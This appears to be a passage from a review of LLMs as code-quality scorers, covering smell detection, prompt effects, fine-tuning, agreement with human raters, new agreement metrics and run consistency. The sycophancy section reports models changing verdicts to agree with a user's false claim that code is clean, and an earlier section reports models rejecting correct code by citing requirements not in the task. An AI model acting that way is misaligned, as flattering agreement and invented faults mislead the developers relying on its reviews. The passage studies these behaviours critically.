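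The first of their three prompts asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and then, if it was "no", an explanation and corrected code. The table shows results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks.

| Model | Error | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct code rejected | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
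| GPT-4o | Buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Correct code rejected | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Buggy code accepted | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct code rejected | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Buggy code accepted | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |

For GPT-4o, the longest prompt prevented all four wrong acceptances but caused 77 more wrong rejections. The verdict came before the explanation in every prompt, so the model became stricter because of the request for an explanation, not because of the text it wrote.

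Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code. Almost half were claims of faulty logic, usually without an example showing the fault, and another 14% cited requirements that were not in the task. Complaints about style were rare.

Tests can't expose an invented smell, so a similar shift would be harder to notice in smell detection. A team can reduce the risk by asking only for the verdict first, then requesting a repair separately if the code is flagged. The effect may be smaller on newer models, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most recent of the three, changed much less than GPT-4o.

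### Surrounding code and specialised tools

Some smells depend on code in other files, and models can still detect them poorly when the prompt includes that code. For Refused Bequest, *iSMELL* (Wu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) included the parent class in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo found 57 of the 83 refused bequests but also flagged 76 of the 165 clean classes. (The paper gives GPT-4 Turbo's precision as 58%, but the accuracy, recall and F1 all imply 43%.) Llama 3 found 73 and flagged 100 clean classes. Their F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.57 are barely above the 0.50 that flagging every class would give.

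These models are old, and Wu and colleagues did not run the same prompt without the parent class. Their results show that the missing file was not the only obstacle, but not how much supplying it helped.

Wu and colleagues designed iSMELL to take detection away from the language model. They trained a small selector on code metrics and a numerical summary of the code's text. For each piece of code and each smell, the selector chose one of seven detection tools. The language model received that tool's verdict and only had to repair the code. The last column below shows the F1 of an ideal selector that always chose the best tool.

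| Smell | GPT-4 Turbo | Best single tool | iSMELL | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Class | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Feature Envy | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Refused Bequest | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The "increase of 35.05%" over language models reported in the abstract is relative and corresponds to a difference of 19.5 percentage points. Compared with the best single tool, the selector helped mainly with Refused Bequest. On Feature Envy, always using the tool Organic would have been better than using the selector.

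The source of the labels is unclear. They more likely come from the three older datasets that supplied the code than from the seven tools, which the paper gives as the source. If the tools had supplied the labels, an ideal selector would find every smelly item, but in the published results it finds only 72%. Labels from the tools would also make the comparison with language models circular.

Later systems have kept this division of labour. In *SmellCC* (2026), an extension for code editors, the static analysis tool SonarQube reports a smell and its location. The extension then selects a prompt written for that smell, and the model DeepSeek-Coder rewrites the code. In the evaluation, SmellCC removed all 37 cases of dead code, and the changed code passed the correctness tests. Only SonarQube detects smells, so its thresholds and false alarms carry over unchanged.

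### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples. It can teach a cut-off that is hard to put into words, if the examples are labelled consistently. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on Code Smell Detection*, tested fine-tuning on four smells in Java code: Data Class, Feature Envy, Complex Method and Complex Conditional (a condition that is hard to follow). Static analysis tools produced the candidate examples, and people reviewed them in two stages.

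The review matters for methods like one in the paper that turns the numbers 1 to 7 into the days of the week. The tool DesigniteJava flags it as complex because it has many branches, but a reader understands it immediately.

The researchers tuned nine models with between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, mostly using methods that train a small addition to the model and leave the original unchanged. The method that worked best for the larger models added about 280,000 trainable parameters to a model with 1.3 billion.

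| Smell | Best model | Parameters | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Class | GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.79 |
| Feature Envy | DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 0.68 |
| Complex Method | DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 billion | 0.67 |
| Complex Conditional | StarCoderBase | 3 billion | 0.50 |

Larger models were not reliably better, and the training method could matter much more than size. On the Complex Method smell, the smallest StarCoderBase model scored 0.07 with one popular training method and at least 0.54 with the other three.

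Zhang and colleagues report that tuned models beat every alternative they tried, including prompted GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The margin in Matthews correlation ranged from 0.33% to 13.69%, so the closest case showed almost no difference. The tuned model for each smell was also the best of 38 combinations of model and training method, and selecting it this way favours tuning when the margin is small.

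The test sets also seem to have been small. The Feature Envy scores are consistent with a set of 62 methods, half of them smelly. Zhang and colleagues say that the larger models substantially outperformed the smaller ones on this smell, but on a set that size the best large model would have made 10 errors and the best small one 14.

### Prompts that claim the code is clean

Developers often mention their own opinion when they ask for a review. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with such an opinion regardless of the evidence. Fahad and colleagues tested for it in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They drew 175 samples for each of four smells from their subset of MLCQ, the dataset rated by professional developers, and kept the natural proportion of smelly samples, about 18%.

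The neutral prompt defined one smell and asked for a grade of none, minor, major or critical. Three other versions changed only the instruction:

- The "contradictory hint" stated that the code followed a well-known set of design principles and was therefore clean.
- The "false premise" stated that a static analysis tool had found nothing.
- The "confirmation bias" version stated that the user was completely sure the code had no smells.

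Fahad and colleagues measured the effect with two rates. The decision flip rate is the share of samples whose verdict changes when the prompt changes. The false alignment rate is meant to be the share of misleading prompts that the model wrongly agrees with. The table gives the range over the three misleading versions, then the result for a fourth, "evidence-first" prompt designed to resist them.

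| Smell and model | Flip rate, misleading | Flip rate, evidence-first | False alignment, misleading | False alignment, evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob, Qwen | 47–51% | 16% | 90–95% | 43% |
| Blob, Llama | 43–48% | 13% | 85–92% | 38% |
| Feature Envy, Qwen | 73% | 20% | 100% | 45% |
| Feature Envy, Llama | 66–70% | 18% | 94–99% | 40% |
| Data Class, Qwen | 62–64% | 46% | 89–95% | 23% |
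| Data Class, Llama | 58–61% | 42% | 83–90% | 21% |
| Long Method, Qwen | 41–53% | 27% | 83–100% | 69% |
| Long Method, Llama | 38–50% | 22% | 79–96% | 61% |

The false premise usually had the strongest effect. With it, neither model found a single case of Feature Envy.

These results show that the wording of a prompt can outweigh the code in determining the grade. They are much weaker evidence of sycophancy, because all three misleading versions also told the model to assign the grade "none", which it could do just by following the instruction. A test for sycophancy would need a prompt that states the opinion and leaves the grade open.

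The false alignment rate has a further problem. Only 42 samples in the entire subset have Feature Envy, so a model could wrongly agree that the code was clean in at most 42 of 175 cases, or 24%. The reported rate for Qwen is 100%. All of Qwen's rates correspond to whole numbers out of 175, so they appear to be the share of all samples that it graded "none", including clean samples for which "none" was correct. A perfect scorer would have a "false alignment" of at least 76% on Feature Envy. (Most of Llama's rates don't correspond to whole numbers out of 175, so they must have some other basis, such as an average over several runs.)

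Many of the flips also corrected wrong verdicts. Qwen graded all 175 Feature Envy samples "none" under each misleading prompt, and 127 of those verdicts were flips, so it must have flagged 127 samples under the neutral prompt, at least 85 of them wrongly. Following the order to answer "none" raised Qwen's accuracy from at most 51% to at least 76%, although it no longer found any smells. The flip rate here, the highest in the study, therefore reflects the neutral prompt's poor results as much as the effect of the misleading prompts.

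### The evidence-first prompt

The evidence-first prompt of Fahad and colleagues starts by quoting the user's comment and telling the model to treat it as an unverified claim. It then gives the definition of the smell, the severity scale and the code, followed by three steps:

1. Go through a checklist of signs of the smell and extract the evidence from the code.
2. Derive the grade from the number of signs. No signs means "none", one or two weak signs mean "minor", two or more clear signs mean "major", and most of the signs mean "critical".
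3. Return the grade, the name of the smell and a short reason.

The rule in the second step gives no grade for a single clear sign. It also treats one weak sign as enough for a smell, which may be why Qwen flagged 134 of the 175 Data Class samples and graded only 41 "none". If about a fifth of these samples were smelly, as in the full subset, around 100 of the flags were false alarms. Excessive flagging would then mostly explain the low false alignment rate of 23%, the prompt's apparent best result for Qwen.

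The required output also puts the grade before the reason. Neither model reasons before its visible reply, so with the "evidence-first" prompt, evidence can influence the grade only if the model writes out the first two steps before the final record.

Fahad and colleagues state that the new prompt reduced flip rates to between 12% and 26%, a relative reduction of more than half. This is true for Blob and Feature Envy. For Data Class, the rates were still 42% and 46%, about a quarter to a third lower than with the misleading prompts. Most of the reductions for Long Method were also less than half.

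The F1 scores look like a clearer success:

| Smell | Qwen, misleading | Qwen, evidence-first | Llama, misleading | Llama, evidence-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob | 0.05–0.09 | 0.51 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.50 |
| Feature Envy | 0 | 0.37 | 0–0.41 | 0.66 |
| Data Class | 0.03–0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04–0.19 | 0.52 |
| Long Method | 0–0.37 | 0.63 | 0.07–0.64 | 0.62 |

However, the paper's table compares the evidence-first prompt only with prompts that tell the model to find nothing, so the gain over a neutral prompt is unknown. The only neutral result in the text is Llama's recall of 0.50 on Long Method, compared with 0.56 for the evidence-first prompt and 0.58 for the contradictory hint. Llama's F1 on this smell was also slightly higher with the contradictory hint than with the evidence-first prompt, which was meant to protect against such hints. For Data Class, Qwen's F1 of 0.24 is below the 0.33 that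 flagging every sample would give if a fifth of the samples were smelly.

Even these scores are hard to trust, because they are inconsistent with the other results. Qwen seems to have flagged 96 Feature Envy samples under the evidence-first prompt. At the published precision of 0.35, about 34 of those flags would be correct. The published recall of 0.39 would then require more than 80 smelly samples, about twice as many as the subset contains.

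Fahad and colleagues also counted the types of words in the models' explanations. With the evidence-first prompt, terms about code structure made up at least 92% of the words they classified, which they take as a sign of evidence-based analysis. But with the confirmation bias version, such terms made up 99% of the classified words in Qwen's explanations for Feature Envy, even though Qwen graded every sample "none". Technical vocabulary in an explanation is therefore no sign that the model examined the code.

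The study added the checklist, the counting rule and the warning about the user's comment together, so its results cannot show which of them helped. Treating a user's claim as unverified is still sensible, and leaving the claim out of the prompt is simpler. No replication on larger 2026 models appears to have been published. A useful replication would include the neutral prompt in every comparison and add a version that wrongly claims the code is smelly, to test whether the evidence-first prompt resists errors in both directions.

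## How closely model ratings match human ratings of quality

Teams also ask LLM scorers for graded judgements, such as how readable a method is or how well a comment describes the code. No textbook sets a threshold for these qualities, so researchers compare the model's ratings with human ratings, usually on a five-point scale. Most of the recent evidence comes from three datasets, which cover code summaries, commit messages and readability. None of them has labels for smells. Readability is the closest of the three to a measure of smells, but a short method can be readable and still have Feature Envy.

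### Results differ sharply between tasks

For *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), Wang, Guo and colleagues collected 450 answers from code models, 150 each for translating a program into another language, generating a function from a description, and summarising code in words. Two people rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the average of their ratings was the reference label. The LLM scorers included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both now old. The table shows Pearson correlations, which are 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The text metrics in the third column measure how many words or characters an answer shares with a model answer.

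| Task | Best LLM scorer | Best text metric | The two people with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Generation | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Summaries | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Wang and colleagues call the LLM scorers near-human on translation and generation. On generation, however, the best one was hardly better than counting matching words, and the LLMs did much worse on summaries. Length seems to have been one reason. The two human raters gave an average of 2.75 to a summary that retold a method step by step, while GPT-4o gave it 5 and described it as concise.

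Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, got a much better result on code summaries. They used 1,163 summaries of 198 long Java and Python functions, with one summary per function written by its developer and up to five by LLMs. Three of nine human raters scored each summary separately for content adequacy (whether it covers what the code does), conciseness and fluency, and the median of their scores was the reference label. On content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python. Agreement was lower on the other two criteria.

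The separate criteria may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A long but complete summary can get a 5 for content and lose points only for conciseness, whereas a rater who gives a single overall score has to balance the two.

Crupi and colleagues gave their raters written guidelines on what each score meant, because agreement among the raters of an older dataset they had planned to use was low, with an alpha of only about 0.2. With the guidelines, alpha among their own raters was between 0.56 and 0.81. When they added the same guidelines to GPT-4-turbo's prompt, its agreement with people fell on all three criteria in both languages, including from 0.36 to 0.03 for conciseness in Python.

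GPT-4-turbo was much worse at judging whether generated code was correct. Cohen's kappa between its judgments and the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, and it judged half of the Java functions that failed their tests to be correct. The model is old, so these figures mainly show that skill at rating prose about code does not carry over to judging the code itself.

### Ratings of readability

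*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 pieces of Java, Python and CUDA (graphics processor) code that people had rated for readability in three earlier studies. Ten models, all now old, rated each piece from 0 to 20 under many prompts and settings, and the researchers converted the scores to the human scale of 1 to 5.

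The correlation between LLM and human readability ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA. An older statistical model, which predicts readability from measurable features of the code, reached 0.31 for Java, though it may have been trained on some of the same snippets. The LLMs rated 65% of the code as readable, compared with 44% for people. The difference was largest for CUDA, at 49% against 16%.

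Noisy labels may account for part of the poor result. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale and colleagues) found that up to a third of the ratings in the available readability datasets were self-contradictory, which limits how closely any scorer can match them.

Ouédraogo and colleagues also found that the models' average error, measured against human scores, was smallest (0.89 points) when the prompt asked a direct question and gave no examples. *Back to the Future* (2026) has since used a prompt of this type with GPT-6.1 Sol, which also lists six criteria that developers value, such as flat nesting and a clear purpose. In CoReEval, such lists barely changed the overall error (0.98 points without them and 1.00 with them) but greatly changed the explanations. For Java tests, the share of explanations that mentioned assertions rose from 15% to 94%, while the error fell by only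 5%.

A small average error is weak evidence that a model's ratings match human ratings. People rated about 90% of the code as neutral or readable, so a scorer that gave every snippet the same score, slightly above the middle of the scale, would also have a small average error, even though it could not tell any two snippets apart.

### Agreement among models

Human ratings are expensive, so Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, proposed predicting whether a model can replace human raters by checking whether several models agree with each other. In their experiments, agreement among the three best models had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the models' agreement with people. The exception was the conciseness of code summaries, where the models agreed with each other but not with people. The people also hardly agreed among themselves,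 with an agreement score of 0.24.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the four scorers based on large models agreed with each other most on the tasks where they agreed most with people. Rank correlations among them were 0.83 to 0.91 for translation, 0.69 to 0.88 for generation and 0.32 to 0.79 for summaries. But three of the four used GPT-4o, so some of this agreement was between scores from the same model. Different models can also make the same mistakes because they share a bias, such as one toward long summaries. Disagreement among models is therefore a much better reason to keep human raters than agreement is to drop them.

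### Why a pooled label flatters the model

Researchers often compare how closely a model matches the combined ratings of several people with how closely those people match each other. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe code changes. Six volunteers scored each message on "What" (how well it captures the change) and "Why" (how well it explains the reason). GPT-4's correlation with the volunteers' average was close to the correlations between pairs of volunteers, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 performed about as well as a person.

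High agreement was easier for GPT-4 to reach than for the volunteers. GPT-4 was compared with an average of six ratings, in which the quirks of individual raters largely cancel out, while each volunteer was compared with only one other volunteer.

A simple formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose every pair of raters has the same correlation r, and all raters use the scale equally widely. One rater's correlation with the average of n others is then

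r / √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If nine people rate some code and the ratings of any two correlate at 0.50, each person's ratings correlate at 0.67 with the average of the other eight. A model that correlates at 0.60 with the average rating therefore appears to beat people when compared with the 0.50 between two people, but a person would have scored about 0.67 on the same test.

The effect is smaller with only two raters, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. The formula estimates that a third rater would correlate with the average of the two at 0.89 for translation and 0.84 for generation. Against these estimates, the best LLM scorer's shortfall grows from 0.05 to 0.08 for translation and from 0.11 to 0.16 for generation. "Near-human" still fairly describes the translation result, but it fits the generation result less well.

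### The matched human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, replace the usual comparison with a matched human baseline. They remove one rater from the panel and pair that person's rating of each item with the median of the remaining ratings. They repeat this for each rater and calculate one alpha over all the pairs. A person and a model then have nearly the same task of matching a pooled label that they did not help to make.

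The researchers applied this to the 1,163 summaries from Crupi and colleagues, 400 commit messages written by developers, and 124 Java methods from CoReEval that nine students had rated for readability. For each dataset, they used the published scores of the LLM scorer that did best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. All values in the table are alphas.

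| Quality rated | People with each other | One person with the rest | Best original LLM with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
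| Commit message, What | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit message, Why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the usual comparison, between the second and last columns, the LLM beats people on "Why" and on readability, but it falls below the matched baseline on all nine. The correction matters most for readability, where the baseline rises from 0.23 to 0.40. The formula above also gives 0.40 for nine raters whose agreement is 0.23, even though it was derived for averages and correlations. For summaries, the baseline hardly changes because the person left out is compared with the median of only two ratings, which is still noisy.

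He and colleagues also treated the LLM as one more member of the panel and compared it with each person individually. People again agreed better with each other than with the LLM on all nine. The difference was only 0.04 for "Why", with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.07. For readability it was 0.07, which could be due to chance in a sample of 124 methods.

### Items on which people disagree

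A single alpha for a whole dataset mixes clear cases with disputed ones, so He et al. sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. They counted a summary as contested if all three ratings differed, and a commit message as contested if its highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Half of the commit messages were contested on "Why". On content, 4% of Java summaries and 12% of Python summaries were contested.

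On the contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging content. Its alpha was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched human baseline was close to zero for both.

Selecting contested summaries can produce this result. A summary is contested because its raters gave it different scores, so those raters are bound to look inconsistent. The LLM's score played no part in the selection. If two people give a summary 2 and 5, they are three points apart, but a third rater who gives it 3 or 4 is only half a point from their midpoint.

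To test this explanation, He and colleagues treated one of the three human ratings as if it came from the LLM, and called a summary contested if the other two differed. The human rater beat the human baseline by more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries (0.48 versus 0.26 in Java, and 0.39 versus 0.30 in Python).

GPT-4's apparent lead on the contested "Why" messages also shrinks under a fairer comparison. Its alpha was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the human raters and 0.57 for the matched baseline. When the researchers used three of the six raters to identify the contested messages and only the other three for the comparison, GPT-4's lead was 0.03. In a further check, a person led by 0.04, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.12. On these messages GPT-4 was about as close to the panel as one of its own members, which is a good result for a model of its age.

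Selection has the opposite effect on items where everyone agreed. If all three raters gave the same score, the human baseline is 1.00 by definition, and an outsider can at best match it. Every model fell significantly short of people on the unanimous summaries, but this result is therefore not very informative. The commit messages allow a fairer test, in which five raters decide which messages are unanimous and the sixth is scored as an outsider. The sixth rater's alpha was 0.93 for "What" and 0.76 for "Why", and GPT-4's was still significantly lower. For readability, the same approach cut Mistral Large's shortfall on the less disputed methods from 0.27 to 0.13, a difference that was no longer significant.

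### Newer models and ensembles

He et al. ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were among the leading models earlier in 2026. They also tested two ensemble scorers, which combine several judgements into one. In CodeVisionary, several LLM agents each write a report with a score, then negotiate until they agree. SE-Jury has one model judge each item using several strategies, then merges the verdicts. Both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because an ensemble needs many model calls per item.

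| Quality rated | Matched human baseline | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
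| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit message, What | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit message, Why | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The three single models perform significantly worse than the matched baseline in every row. They also don't consistently beat the much older scorers from the original studies. Claude Opus 4.8 does so in four of the nine rows, and the other two models in two each.

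That comparison favours the older scorers, however. Each was the best of several models on the same labels, with a prompt that suited it, and the newer models had to use that prompt word for word. The choice of prompt can matter more than the differences in the table. In the original study, GPT-4-turbo's alpha for conciseness in Java was 0.40 with the prompt the researchers selected and between 0.16 and 0.20 with the other three. The results show that a newer model does not automatically agree better with people, but they don't show how well it could do with a prompt chosen for it.

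The very low alpha values for conciseness are probably due to models scoring more strictly than people, rather than to poor judgement. Alpha, unlike a correlation, drops if one rater is consistently stricter than another. People found most of the summaries concise, and their average scores in Java were between 4.4 and 5 for every source of summaries. For example, CodeLlama 7B gave a 3 to 354 of the 594 Java summaries where the median human score was 5, and its alpha was −0.64.

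Ensembles helped in some cases and hurt in others. Readability was the only quality on which both ensembles scored above the matched baseline, with 0.52 for CodeVisionary and 0.46 for SE-Jury. Neither lead was significant in the main analysis, but CodeVisionary's was significant when the researchers compared it with a person on the same labels. Some of its lead may come from combining several agents' scores, which gives a less erratic result than one student's rating, and a panel of people would have the same advantage.

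SE-Jury shows that adding judgements doesn't always make ratings better. Its ratings on "Why" had no agreement with human ratings, although the small model it runs on did fairly well on "Why" by itself, according to the next measure.

### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Nine separate alphas make it awkward to rank scorers, and they aren't comparable across datasets. He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), on which 0 means no better than random scoring and 1 means as close to individual raters as they are to each other. It uses three distances for each item:

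- C is the average difference between the ratings of two people.
- D is the average difference between the model's rating and a person's.
- R is the average difference between a random rating and a person's. The random ratings follow the overall frequencies of the human scores, so they reflect how people use the scale but not the item itself.

The weight of an item is w = R − C, or zero if that is negative. An item counts for a lot if people agree on it much better than a random scorer would, and for nothing if they don't. The score is

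HCA = sum of w × (R − D) / sum of w × (R − C)

The top of the fraction is the model's improvement on random scoring, and the bottom is the improvement that people achieve. The paper works through an example with three items, in which all five scores are equally common overall:

| Human ratings | C | R | w | Model's rating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
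| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

For the first item, random ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from the human rating, so the average distance, R, is 2. The third item is excluded because the three people's ratings are further apart than random ratings would be. The model's weighted improvement over random rating is 2 × (2 − 1) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.33) = 2.67, and the people's is 2 × (2 − 0) + 0.67 × (1.33 − 0.67) = 4.44. HCA is 2.67 / 4.44 = 0.60, so the model's improvement is 60% of the people's.

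This weighting greatly reduces the influence of disputed items without requiring a cut-off. Disputed messages make up half of the "Why" dataset but only 17% of its total weight. On "Why", the open model QwQ-32B had an HCA of 0.91 and GPT-4 had 0.87, ahead of the three newer models at 0.75 to 0.80. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.62 when used alone, compared with 0.53 in CodeVisionary and 0.05 in SE-Jury. Across all nine rows, CodeVisionary improved on GPT-5.4-mini alone in six and SE-Jury in four.

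Like alpha, HCA depends on how strict a scorer is. Suppose people unanimously give 5 to nine summaries and 4 to a tenth. A model that gives 4 to the nine and 3 to the tenth ranks the summaries as people do, but its HCA is −1. For conciseness in Java, the three newer models had HCAs between −0.32 and −0.42. They may have been worse than random at matching the human ratings and still have ranked the summaries sensibly.

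### Why high readability scores say little

On readability, nearly every model appears close to human level by this measure. CodeVisionary has an HCA of 1.13, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has 1.01. The three newer models have HCAs of 0.85 to 0.88, but their alphas were below 0.20.

The students disagreed so much that their ratings were barely closer to each other than to random ratings. He and colleagues measure this with discriminative power, the average weight w divided by the average human distance C. It is 0.19 for readability and 2.30 for the content of Java summaries. If two students typically differed by one point on a method, a random rating would differ from a student's by at most about 1.2 points. The HCA scale from 0 to 1 would then cover at most about a fifth of a point, so small differences in distance change HCA a lot.

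Under these conditions, a scorer can do well without looking at the code. Suppose three people rate one method 3, 4 and 5, and another method 1, 2 and 3. Two people rating the same method differ by 1.33 points on average, and a rating drawn at random from all six differs from theirs by 1.44. A scorer that gives both methods a 3 differs from theirs by only 1 point on average. Its HCA is (1.44 − 1) / (1.44 − 1.33) = 4, above the human level of 1, even though it gives the better and worse methods the same rating.

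A score near 1 is therefore no evidence that a model judges readability as well as a person does. The confidence intervals also overlap too much to rank most of the models. He and colleagues recommend reporting HCA with discriminative power and the results for each level of human agreement.

### When a model's ratings resemble a person's

How well people agree with each other on a criterion is the best predictor of how well a model agrees with them. Across the nine rows, the matched human baseline has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the alpha of the best original scorer and about 0.8 with the alpha of Claude Opus 4.8. The rows overlap, since six of them describe the same set of summaries, but the pattern is clear. Model ratings were closest to human ratings on the content of summaries and the "Why" of commit messages, and much further off on fluency and readability.

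How closely a model matches human ratings also depends on how much the raters agreed on the item. GPT-4's alpha for "What" was 0.87 on messages with unanimous ratings, 0.51 where the ratings were one point apart and 0.15 on contested messages. A team could let a model rate the clear cases and send the contested ones to people, but it would first have to identify the contested cases, and these studies used human ratings to do that. There are exceptions to the trend. For conciseness in Python, GPT-4-turbo agreed less with unanimous raters (0.18) than with partly divided ones (0.29), possibly because most of the unanimously rated items had the same score and alpha is low when ratings hardly vary.

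The type of task doesn't reliably predict how closely model ratings match human ratings. Agreement on code summaries was the worst in one study and fairly good in another, depending on who wrote the summaries and what the raters had to judge. Good agreement on a summary's content therefore doesn't justify using the same model to grade the severity of a Blob or an Eager Test.

None of the datasets described so far has been used for a comparable study of smells, and most could not support one. According to He and colleagues, a matched baseline needs at least four raters per item to remove much of the noise. Most items in MLCQ, and many in the study by Souza and colleagues, have fewer than four.

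## Whether the same scorer gives the same answer again

A scorer that agrees well with people on one run is of limited use if it gives different ratings on the next. Some of the variation is random and shows up when a team runs the same model twice in a row. Over several months, the provider may also change or withdraw the model. An independent team repeating a published study faces both problems and also needs the original prompts, code and data.

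### Why identical runs can differ

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the software around it draws one piece at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes them. Suppose a model's verdict at a temperature of 1 is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "yes" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. At 0, it always takes the most likely piece, so the verdict should be "yes" every time.

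Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Baltes and colleagues trace this partly to arithmetic on graphics processors. The processor rounds every intermediate result, so a long sum can come out slightly different if it adds the numbers in another order, and the order can depend on which other requests it is handling. If two pieces of text are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the output depends on that choice. A temperature of 0 can also make the answers worse, for example more repetitive.

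The prompt can affect consistency more than temperature does. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025), models judged whether two pieces of code were clones, meaning near-copies or code that does the same job. Changing the temperature generally moved the consistency of their answers by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the prompt moved it by more than 0.4 for Llama 3.1 and Mistral, while o3-mini stayed consistent with every prompt; all three models are now old.

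### The consistency rate

The consistency rate is the share of items on which a scorer gives the same verdict when run twice with the same prompt:

consistency rate = items with the same verdict in both runs / all items

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) measured whether scorers repeat their answers on CodeJudgeBench, where the scorer must pick the better of two answers to a programming task, one correct and one incorrect. The study used 2,409 pairs of repaired programs, 2,103 pairs of newly written programs and 840 pairs of tests. It ran each scorer twice at a temperature of 0.6, starting a fresh conversation each time.

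| Scorer | Code repair | Code generation | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 84% | 71% |
| GPT (version not given) | 93% | 85% | 70% |

Choosing at random between the two answers in each pair would give a consistency rate of 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did no better than that on test generation, and its accuracy, averaged over both orders of the answers, was also 50%. Qwen3-4B was much more consistent on easy pairs than on hard ones, with rates ranging from 97% on easy repairs to 59% on hard tests.

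About 44% of Qwen3-4B's replies contained a readable verdict, and its published rates appear to leave out the rest. A team that needed a verdict for every item would find this model far less dependable than the table suggests.

A scorer can also be highly consistent and still make many errors. On code repair, Qwen3-4B picked the wrong program in about 23% of comparisons but changed its choice between runs in only 9%. Whenever it changed its choice, one of the two runs was wrong, which accounts for about 4 of the 23 percentage points. So both runs gave the same wrong answer in roughly 19% of comparisons. Irrelevant information can even raise consistency. When the prompt described the first answer's tone as confident, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's consistency on code generation rose from 59% to 86%, because it picked the first answer about 92% of the time.

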